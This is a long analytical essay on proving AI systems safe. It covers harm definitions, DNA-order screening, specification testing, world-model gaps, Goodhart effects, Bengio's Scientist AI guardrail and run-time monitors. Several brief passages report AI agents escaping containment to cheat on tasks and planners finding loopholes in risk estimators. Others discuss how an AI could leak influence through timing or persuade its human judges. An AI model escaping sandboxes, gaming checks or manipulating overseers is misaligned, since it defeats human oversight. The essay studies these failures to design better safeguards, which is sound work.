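This handles a case that a simple comparison with what would have happened otherwise gets wrong. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. By the simple comparison, the heart attack did no harm, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. In the causal model, the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so H2 is satisfied. H1 is satisfied if we take being alive as the default, and H3 is satisfied because the real alternative was no worse than what happened. Beckers and colleagues give a military version, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to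 destroy. A gatekeeper that used the simple comparison could approve a killing whenever another deadly threat was already on its way.

The definition is harder to apply when people disagree about the default. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, and later considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The two cases can have the same equations and utilities, yet most Americans would say that only the waiter was harmed, because waiters in the United States expect tips. The definition gives this answer only if the modeller sets the default to "no clubs" in the first case and "a tip" in the second. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, but it also lets a developer change the verdict by changing one number. The certificate therefore has to include a justification for every default, so that examiners can check it.

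The list of available actions matters as much. A self-driving car meets a stationary car on a motorway and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Escaping uninjured has a utility of 1, Bob's injury 0.5, and crashing into the other car 0. The manufacturer's model has two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed Bob because his outcome was below the default, but it did not strictly harm him because doing nothing would have led to 0. Bob says he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as a third action, the car strictly harmed him. A developer whose specification forbids only strict harm could therefore make a system compliant by leaving a safer option out of the model.

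A specification that forbids strict harm can also be impossible to satisfy. Beckers and colleagues discuss a parent who must choose which of two children will live. By their definition, either choice strictly harms the parent, so a system facing that choice would violate the specification either way.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares an action with a default action instead of a default utility. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm by this definition, which Beckers and colleagues find plainly wrong. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they also developed a measure of the amount of harm. By this measure, a waiter who gets no tip where 20% is customary loses 20%, however large a tip the customer could have left. But they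 argue that adding up such amounts over many people, weighted by probability, is not always right, and a specification for a superintelligence would need some rule for combining them.

These definitions are precise enough for a proof, and they replace vague disagreements about harm with specific ones about defaults and options, which people can at least debate. But they work best on small models. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general. They expect no trouble in practice because their models have few variables, but a model of everything a superintelligence might affect would have a great many.

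### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order for researchers need to refuse orders that could help someone cause an epidemic. This is a useful example because one version of the requirement is easy to specify, while another is one that no one is close to being able to specify.

The easy version of the specification uses a fixed list. The rule might be that the machine never fills an order containing a sequence on a forbidden list. Because this rule concerns only strings of letters, engineers can use ordinary methods to prove that the machine's software follows it. A stricter rule is that the machine fills only orders on an approved list. If someone forgets an entry on the forbidden list, the machine may make something dangerous, whereas a missing entry on the approved list only blocks something useful. However, the stricter rule also prevents the machine from making anything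 new until somebody has approved it.

Dalrymple and colleagues include both an easy and a hard version of the problem. The easy version is to build machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which they say needs no complex specification. The hard version is to refuse whatever could do harm. Their worked example of screening asks for the rejection of any sequence that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. A formal version would have to define "could be used" and model human biology. A list of known hazards would not be enough, because a superintelligence that designed molecules would mostly produce new ones.

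Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argued in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that proving a piece of DNA safe for humans would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. He also objected more generally that somebody still has to show that a specification and a world model match reality, and that this effort might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is similarly sceptical of promised safety proofs for DNA synthesis machines and drones.

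The proponents answered that they had meant the narrow property. For instance, a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show that a rogue AI cannot make the machine produce anything else. Omohundro added that they had claimed only that if a system guarantees a property, a formal proof of this exists and is worth making explicit where practical. They had never claimed that formal methods could find and guarantee the rules for any safety property one might want.

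This answer works for the machine, because a guarantee that no AI can override the list would be valuable and today's tools can plausibly deliver it. But Tegmark and Omohundro did make the broader claim that the critics attributed to them, since their own example of the terrorist group required a proof that a molecule is safe for humans. With an approved list, the board makes all the biological judgements, and the proof adds nothing to them. An examiner should therefore ask who maintains the list and how they decide what goes on it. Governments can be slow to issue such standards. In October 2025, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) asked the US government, in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, to release its updated framework for screening DNA orders.

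The same solution would work badly for a superintelligence as a whole. People could restrict it to outputs they had already approved, but then it could not give them anything new.

### Systems that met their specifications and failed

Even in narrow fields, experts leave things out of formal specifications. A device and a Wi-Fi router use a handshake to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side be sure of the other's identity. In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on the same handshake.

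The handshake has four messages, and the device installs the key after the third. The router resends the third message if it receives no reply, so an attacker can block the reply to make the device install the same key again and reset its packet counter. The device encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter, so after the reset it reuses the same streams. An attacker who knows what one packet contained can compare it with its encrypted form to recover the stream, then use that stream to decrypt any other packet encrypted with it.

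Both theorems were still true, because the attacker never learned the key or impersonated anyone. The proof did not require a device to install each key only once, because nobody had thought of that requirement. Software updates stopped the reinstallation, and in 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a formal analysis that included key reinstallation and showed that the updated protocol resists the attack. The Wi-Fi specification could be improved after an attack exposed the gap, but a superintelligence might not allow a second attempt.

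A specification can also cause harm by forbidding too much. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a shifting wind. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when both main legs of the landing gear carried weight. It allowed the wing panels that help slow the aircraft to deploy only under the same condition or when the wheels were spinning fast. Such rules had a good reason. Two years earlier, reverse thrust had deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, killing all 223 people on board. But at Warsaw the aircraft touched down on one leg and its wheels slid on the water without spinning up, so the software blocked both systems until the other leg came down about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

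The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the bad weather. No formal proof was involved, but the software met its requirements, which is all a proof could have shown. The requirements used "weight on both legs" to stand for "on the ground", and on that runway the aircraft was on the ground without weight on both legs. For every action a specification forbids, an examiner should look for a situation in which not taking that action would be disastrous. "Do not resist shutdown" and "never act without approval" both need this check.

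### Why a strong optimiser widens the gap

Unlike the Warsaw software, a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal may in effect look for situations in which its rules fail, because the options that score highest often include those where the measure differs from the real aim. This is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an AI given a proxy, a goal that mentions only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Limited resources force trade-offs between these attributes. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. The main theorem is that the final result can be worse than any given level. It requires that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either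 impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Their example is a system that recommends videos. The people who run it care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and the true value is A + B + C + D. Resources limit A² + B² + C² + D² to 100. The proxy is A + B, because those two are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system gradually shifts resources from C and D to A and B:

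| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy and the true value rise together, so the proxy would seem to work in early tests. A weak optimiser that stopped at the third row would do little damage. In the last step, the proxy rises by about 0.14 while the true value falls by almost 1.9. The damage is limited here only because no attribute can go below 0.

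A specification that includes everything that matters can still fail if its weights are slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at a stepping stone or move on to its real goal. The goal is worth a large amount M, but reaching it commits the agent to a long time in a state worth nothing. If the proxy reward mistakenly assigns the stepping stone a value of M/20, the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying there forever.

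Dalrymple and colleagues reply that they require a safety specification to be something a system can satisfy completely, not a quantity to maximise. This requirement is meant to remove the pressure to optimise. A tank level of 60 satisfies "at most 100" as fully as a level of 20, so the controller gains nothing by going lower.

This is correct about the specification, but the system usually also has a task, which it may still optimise. In the video example, suppose the task is to maximise A, and the specification requires only that B be at least 5. The best permitted state has A at about 8.7, B at 5, and C and D at 0. This fully satisfies the specification, but the true value is 13.7, even lower than before. If the specification requires all four attributes to be at least 4, the system can raise A only to 7.2, and the true value is 19.2. So minimum levels work well, but only if they cover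 everything that matters. Giving the task itself a target that can be met, such as "A of at least 6, then stop", would further reduce the pressure to optimise. Companies competing to build the most capable system may not want to stop at such a target.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. One is to make the AI leave every attribute that the proxy omits unchanged, which is hard to enforce for attributes nobody has listed. The other is for people to keep revising the proxy. This can work if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react, does not waste resources, and does not hinder the revisions. If the AI might waste resources, people can guarantee no better outcome than they would get by switching it off at once. A superintelligence might well act too fast for such revisions, and its willingness to accept them is one of the things the certificate is supposed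 to establish.

### Testing a specification

An examiner can test a specification before anyone has built the system or found a proof. The tests come from work on ordinary programs. A specification for such a program usually has a precondition that defines valid inputs and a postcondition that defines acceptable outputs.

The quickest test is whether every program would satisfy the specification, which would make it worthless. This happens when no input satisfies the precondition or when every output satisfies the postcondition. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to try to prove that a specification is trivial in one of these ways.

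A trivial formal statement can look very similar to a serious one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. Correctly formalized, the theorem is that there is a point x whose value is at least as high as the value at every point y. Swapping "there is a point x" and "every point y" gives a different statement, that for every y there is some x whose value is at least as high. This is always true, because x can be y itself. "There is a switch that stops the system in every situation" and "in every situation there is a switch that stops the system" differ in the same way. The second allows a different switch for each situation, so nobody may know which one to press.

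The next step is to search for disasters that the specification would permit. People write down outcomes it must reject and run the formula on each. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an automatic version that alters correct outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. One AI-written specification was for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the test showed that an empty result always satisfies it, which is the same fault as in the tank controller that never opens its valve.

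Test cases written by people trying to break something can reveal faults in a specification that other tests miss. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors write "hacks", which are inputs designed to make one another's solutions fail. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that had passed all the official tests. A regulator could copy this by paying outsiders for each disaster they find that a proposed specification would permit. Finding none would not prove that the specification rules out every disaster.

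The remaining test is to have two teams write the specification separately, then use a program to find cases that one version permits and the other forbids. People then only have to judge concrete cases, which is easier than reading a formula. For the tank, one version might limit the level only at each whole minute, and the other at every moment. The first would permit a surge to 103 that subsides between checks, while the second would forbid it. The owner can say immediately whether such a surge matters.

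Lahiri reports on TiCoder, a tool that asks programmers to settle ambiguities, such as whether "remove duplicates" should turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with the tool. Neither an AI-written specification nor the reference version it is checked against deserves automatic trust. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds, picked out 61 suspicious references, and found probable defects in 36 of them. After they repaired one reference, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

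All these tests rely on someone recognising a disaster when they see it. If two teams both forget about key reinstallation, comparing their specifications won't reveal the mistake. Persuasion is a worse problem, because a system that has manipulated the people who judge the test cases may win their sincere approval. A commenter on the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could construct a specification that AIs won't exploit human psychology.

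### Specifications written by AI

AI has made proofs easier to produce, and many people hope it will do the same for specifications. The main difficulty, as Lahiri points out, is that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. A model can learn to write proofs by trial and error against a proof checker, but no comparable tool can check whether a specification matches what people want.

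Results from 2026 show that AI models can write correct formal specifications, but not yet reliably. Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 programming problems in ordinary language and asked for formal specifications. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8%, other leading models on 51% to 58%, and open models on at most 25.5%. Stronger models have appeared since. The failed specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. Models often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct programs. An AI model used to judge the specifications missed 26% of the failures that tests caught, so an examiner should not accept another model's approval as sufficient.

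Wang and colleagues examined 13,716 files in which AI had written both the specification and the proof. Of those the verifier accepted, only 42.3% raised no warning when checked for triviality, behaviour on test cases and agreement with a reference. The test cases alone rejected 23.6%. Of the files that passed the test cases, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent does not show that they differ, and some references were themselves wrong. In one of the clear failures, though, the program had to return the shortest list in a collection, but the specification required only that the result have the right length. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would have accepted [9].

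AI translators also tend to correct mistakes without saying so. Cornish and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*, and found a lot of it in every model they tested that had been specially trained to translate mathematics into formal language. General-purpose models did it much less. Tolmach and Klaus quote one of the paper's examples, in which the input deliberately stated that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translator made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition can never hold, and the false claim becomes provable.

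*LeanSide* (2026) measured the problem in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so misrepresentation was more common where a check is most needed. If a developer's safety argument contains a mistake, formalizing it may well produce a corrected argument for a different conclusion, and the proof will then succeed.

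*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) calls a specification "misled" if it follows a faulty implementation instead of the requirement. Checking the program against that specification only confirms that the program does what it already does, including the fault. The paper proposes having the model work out the expected conditions from the requirement alone before it sees any code. Examiners of a superintelligence could similarly require that people agree on the specification and test it before the developer designs the system.

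## Checking whether the world model matches the world

A verifier applies the specification to what the world model predicts, so even a specification that forbids every real harm fails if the predictions are wrong. The difference between the predictions and what happens is called the model gap. Kang and Kim point out that many proofs can share the same checker, axioms and definitions, but examiners have to compare the model with reality again for each system. No proof can replace this comparison, and an adversary may also be looking for differences between the model and reality.

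### The scale of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

| Level | World model | What an examiner can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the code | Very little |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models with probabilities | Whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
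| 3 | One or more such causal models, perhaps written with AI, which experts audit in full | Every assumption |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The proof and the physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification alone |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, level 0 because the developer has not stated the assumptions and level 5 because the claim needs none. The claim "This program never reads invalid memory, whatever data arrives" can reach level 5. No claim about harm can, because for any sentence there is a possible world in which somebody has wired a bomb to go off when a microphone detects that sentence.

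Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues note that toxicity also depends on the state of the human cells exposed to the molecule, and people have to infer that state from observations.

One system can combine several levels, such as level 5 for its sensors and a much weaker one for its users. A guarantee that relies on both is only as good as the weaker model. World models usually describe physical objects, but Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a guardrail's model must also predict how people respond, because many of the unforeseen effects of AI will be social. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and readable, since such a model would itself be an AGI. For a superintelligence, the part of the model that covers people would therefore probably be at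 level 3 or below.

### Sound abstraction and two kinds of uncertainty

A model is a sound abstraction if it allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows things that can't. Suppose a model of the water tank records only which ten-centimetre band the level is in. If the real water can rise from 78 to 81 centimetres in a minute, the model must allow a step from the band "70 to 80" to the band "80 to 90". If the model allows a matching step for everything the real water can do, then every sequence of changes in the real tank has a matching sequence in the model. A proof that the level in the model never exceeds the limit then also applies to the real tank.

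A world model can be vague and still be right. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which is useful if 50 is safe. But the more a model allows, the less anyone can prove with it. If a model of a water tank allows the water to rise by any amount, the model is sound, but the only controller anyone can prove safe in it is one that never opens the valve.

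The model also has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, the probabilities are known. For example, if records of thousands of pumps show that one in a hundred fails each year, the model can use 1%. In the second, nobody can defend a particular probability, such as the chance that a neighbour will connect a second tank to the water main. This second kind is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

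Suppose the tank overflows only if the pump fails and the neighbour has connected a second tank. If a modeller guesses that the neighbour is 50% likely to connect one, the estimated overflow risk is 0.5% a year. Without that guess, the modeller must use the worse case, in which the second tank is connected and the risk is 1%. The 1% figure holds whatever the neighbour does, as long as the neighbour cannot affect the pump.

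Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, with a set of possible behaviours for each person and a proof that covers them all. For a superintelligence, the set would have to include anything the system could persuade someone to do. If that means everything a person can physically do, almost no useful output would pass.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests instead limiting how much information an AI can output, on the assumption that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than some number N of bits. Such a limit would be simple enough for a proof. But the commenter concedes that nobody knows a good value for N, and that an AI could leak extra bits through the time it takes to answer. Even a single bit can do great damage if the question is whether to launch a missile.

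### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, shows what a proof can achieve when the relevant part of the world is small. If two aircraft are on course to meet, it advises the pilot, for example, to climb or descend. The advice comes from a large table that engineers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of such encounters.

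In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out the positions and speeds at which each kind of advice is safe. Using a theorem prover designed for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, they proved that a pilot who follows the advice in these situations will avoid a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They then compared these safe situations with the advice the real system gave and found cases where the two conflicted.

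The theorem depends on a few assumptions. There are only two aircraft, and the other one flies in a straight line at constant speed. The system has exact positions and speeds for both. The pilot obeys within a fixed delay and accelerates at no less than a stated rate.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally in 12 seconds. One pilot is told to climb, reacts after 5 seconds, and accelerates at a quarter of g up to 25 feet per second. After 12 seconds the aircraft is about 136 feet higher, which is enough to avoid a near collision. If the pilot takes 8 seconds to react, the aircraft gains only about 61 feet. If the pilot reacts on time but the other aircraft also starts to climb, at 5 feet per second, the gap is about 76 feet. Either change leads to a near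 collision without contradicting the theorem.

Pilots also do not always follow a collision-avoidance system's instructions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The older system that ACAS X is meant to replace had told one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend.

The proof is still valuable because its list of assumptions is short enough for pilots and engineers to discuss every one and compare them with decades of radar records. Nobody has such records of how people behave around a superintelligence.

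### Physical effects below the model

A proof about software also relies on a world model, here a description of the processor and its memory. It usually assumes that reading a memory location returns the value that a program last wrote there. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can make this false by rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells, which causes an electrical disturbance that changes bits in neighbouring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

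A year later, Google researchers used Rowhammer to gain full control of a computer from an ordinary program. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory can therefore be valid even if the program changes other programs' memory. In 2025 Chris Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto showed that AI hardware is vulnerable too. They produced the effect in the memory of an Nvidia GPU and found that changing one bit could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%.

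Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, reveals secrets without changing data. A modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses. A proof cannot rule out such a leak if its model describes only the results of instructions and not their timing. The developers of seL4 had already said that their proof of confidentiality did not cover timing.

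Much simpler assumptions have also failed. In 2026 Anthropic found that test environments it had assumed to be isolated were connected to the internet. OpenAI made a similar mistake that July about the environment its agents escaped from.

### Small errors over many steps

No world model is perfect, so the examiner needs to know how much the model's errors weaken the guarantee. If the chance of error at each step is at most ε, the framework puts the chance of completing n steps without an error at no less than (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, that lower bound is about 37% for a million steps.

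A system that makes one decision a second takes about 31.5 million steps in a year. With the same ε, the guarantee is practically zero by the end of that year. To keep it at 99% for the year, ε would have to be about 3 × 10^-10, or one error in roughly three billion steps.

The calculation requires ε to hold at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps, so an average error rate is not enough. For example, a million runs of a million steps could each contain exactly one error, each at a different step. The error rate at every step would be one in a million, but no run would be free of errors.

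It is hardly possible to measure such a small ε directly. A run of n tests without an error supports a failure rate below about 3/n, so an examiner would need more than nine billion error-free steps, which would take about 300 years at one step a second. Three hundred copies of the system could do it in one year, but only if each step were an independent and representative test. If the model leaves out an effect such as pressure in the water main, all the copies may miss it.

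We learn more from testing a simple model than a complex one. Worden imagines a calculator that looks up answers in a huge table of unexplained multiplication facts. Even if it passes 120 tests, we have no reason to trust its next answer. If a calculator instead uses a known method of multiplication, a few tests of the method support all its other answers. Black-box simulators at level 1 are more like the table, whereas the model behind the ACAS X proof consists mostly of well-tested laws of motion.

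An examiner should also estimate the chance that the model leaves out something important. If that chance is 2%, and such an omission would invalidate the guarantee, the examiner cannot be more than 98% confident in the guarantee, however small ε seems in tests. The world may also change in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars after getting used to them, so an error rate measured earlier would no longer apply.

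### Planners that find the model's errors

A planner makes errors in the world model more dangerous because it chooses which situations arise. Suppose the model wrongly rates one plan in a million as safe. A plan picked at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of being one of these, but a superhuman planner that compares a billion plans will come across about a thousand of them. If the same errors make these plans look faster or cheaper than they are, they may rank at the top. Nearly all the plans the AI proposes could then be wrongly rated as safe.

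This can happen even if the planner intends no harm. It is the same effect as Goodhart's law, with a faulty prediction in place of a faulty measure. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the component that estimates risk. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes similar behavior in recent agents, including some that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks.

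One remedy is for the specification to require the system to stay in conditions where people have good evidence that the model is accurate. This works for conditions like temperature or speed, but new inventions and new arguments are by definition outside familiar conditions.

As another remedy, against an AI that hides something dangerous in an acceptable answer, Ammann proposes requiring the AI to prove that its answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it one bit of influence. Most practical tasks have many good answers, so Ammann also suggests a weaker rule that limits how much choice the AI has. An AI that may choose freely among 1,024 acceptable plans has ten bits of influence.

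### Dickson's objection and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that for the most serious AI threats, nobody will have a good enough world model in the near term. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would reduce a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

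Dickson considers living things far harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the full effects of a new virus may take years to appear. A simulation also needs data about the starting state. In 2024, Google scientists published a 1.4-petabyte map of about a millionth of a human brain. At that rate, mapping the whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

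Ammann replies that a sound model needs neither an exact simulation nor complete starting data. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for instance, one could check that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but errors of that kind are safe.

David Manheim objects that Dickson attacks stronger claims than the framework makes. The framework's examples include narrower claims, such as AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time. Omohundro says physical devices should also be designed for proof. Chip designers, for example, already follow rules that make circuits behave as intended. A proof about the software is enough if attackers can reach a system only through its digital channels, but a proof that covers physical attacks also needs a model of the device.

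Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method assumes something about the world. A formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

These replies answer the demand for exact simulation, and the history of engineering supports them. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers had many collapsed bridges to learn from, and a bridge does not search for flaws in the theory, as a superintelligence might. Rowhammer also shows that chips that follow the design rules can behave in ways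 their designers did not intend.

The argument from dangerous plans is weaker. An AI only has to predict the results of the plan it carries out, but a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. Even if the AI has an accurate model of the world, that model may be stored in its weights in a form nobody can read.

Every method needs assumptions, which is a good reason to prefer explicit ones but not evidence that they are true. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves infer that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure some kind of safety, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. The ban would then remain in force under the petition's condition.

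Ammann also limits the approach in two ways that matter for the ban. It suits fields that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It is also meant for AI that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, which a superintelligence could probably do.

Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed fields when they defend the approach as feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. He calls the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible". His dismissal goes too far for power grids and aircraft, as the ACAS X proof shows. But nobody has yet produced such a model for a world that includes a superintelligence and the people it talks to.

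### Scientist AI and the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio proposes that a machine learn many theories of the world and weigh them by the evidence, so that people do not have to write a single correct model. In this design, called Scientist AI, a predictor with no goals of its own estimates whether an action would do harm. The predictor can serve as a guardrail for another AI.

A simple guardrail would average the theories' predictions, but the true theory might be in a minority and have little effect on the average. Bengio and colleagues (2024) let the most pessimistic plausible theory decide:

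1. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, theories that predicted them well become more probable and the others less so.
2. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it.
3. For each proposed action, it takes the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts. If this exceeds a limit, it blocks the action.

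Suppose four theories remain after some data:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average prediction is about 3.6%. If α is 0.05, the guardrail drops D, because 2% is less than 0.05 × 100%, and uses C's 20%. If α is 0.01, D stays and the estimate is 90%.

The theorem is that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list. While it is on the list, the estimate is never below the true chance of harm. The true theory seldom becomes much less plausible because it generates the data. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For example, if its prior is one in a thousand, there is at least a 99% chance that its probability never falls below one in 100,000.

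The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start and that the guardrail can compute the probabilities. It also makes the guardrail extremely cautious when the true theory is complicated. A common rule halves a theory's prior for each extra bit needed to write it down. A theory of only 100 bits, far too short to describe a person, then has a prior of about 10^-30. For 99% confidence, α would have to be below 10^-32, so a theory with almost no support in the data could still block an action.

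Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a small artificial problem. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and too high a reward caused an explosion. The rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no values, and the 1,024 candidate patterns included the true one by design. Across 10,000 runs for each setting, a very small α blocked almost every action, which kept the agent safe but earned little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment shows that the guardrail can trade reward for safety in a small problem, which leaves open whether it can do so with a realistic model of the world.

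The method has an advantage when an agent could tamper with the record of harm. One theory may describe the harm that occurs, and another the harm that is recorded. Both fit the data equally well until the first tampering, so a small enough α probably keeps both on the list. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, even though no data yet show that tampering is possible.

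The predictor might also be dishonest. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to prevent this through training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The training also never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world.

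Under the paper's main theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because causing a difficult kind of harm takes many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such answers. An examiner would still need evidence about both R and C for a real system.

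Even then, the theorem would not close the model gap, because it concerns safety according to the best conclusions one can draw from the training data. Whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards is a separate question, as the paper states. An honest predictor that has never seen evidence of some danger may approve a plan that leads to it. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

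*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. If the guardrail is as intelligent as the system it guards, there seems to be little reason to use the untrusted system. People could then use only the predictor, with ordinary, readable code around it to carry out actions. But a predictor that could judge every plan of a superintelligence would probably outperform all humans too. The ban would then apply to the guardrail as well, and somebody would have to show that it was safe before anyone built it.

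Scientist AI is also still in development. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components.

### Monitoring the model in use

If nobody can show in advance that the world model is accurate, a run-time monitor can still compare the model's predictions with what happens. When they differ, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. Hatfield-Dodds considers such monitors an excellent idea, but thinks they would be pointless if the developer really had a guarantee. But a developer has good reason to use both, because the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, which the monitor tests.

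Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, although nobody had proved a limit on the error. A monitor could detect when the ball's motion departs from the prediction and switch to a backup controller.

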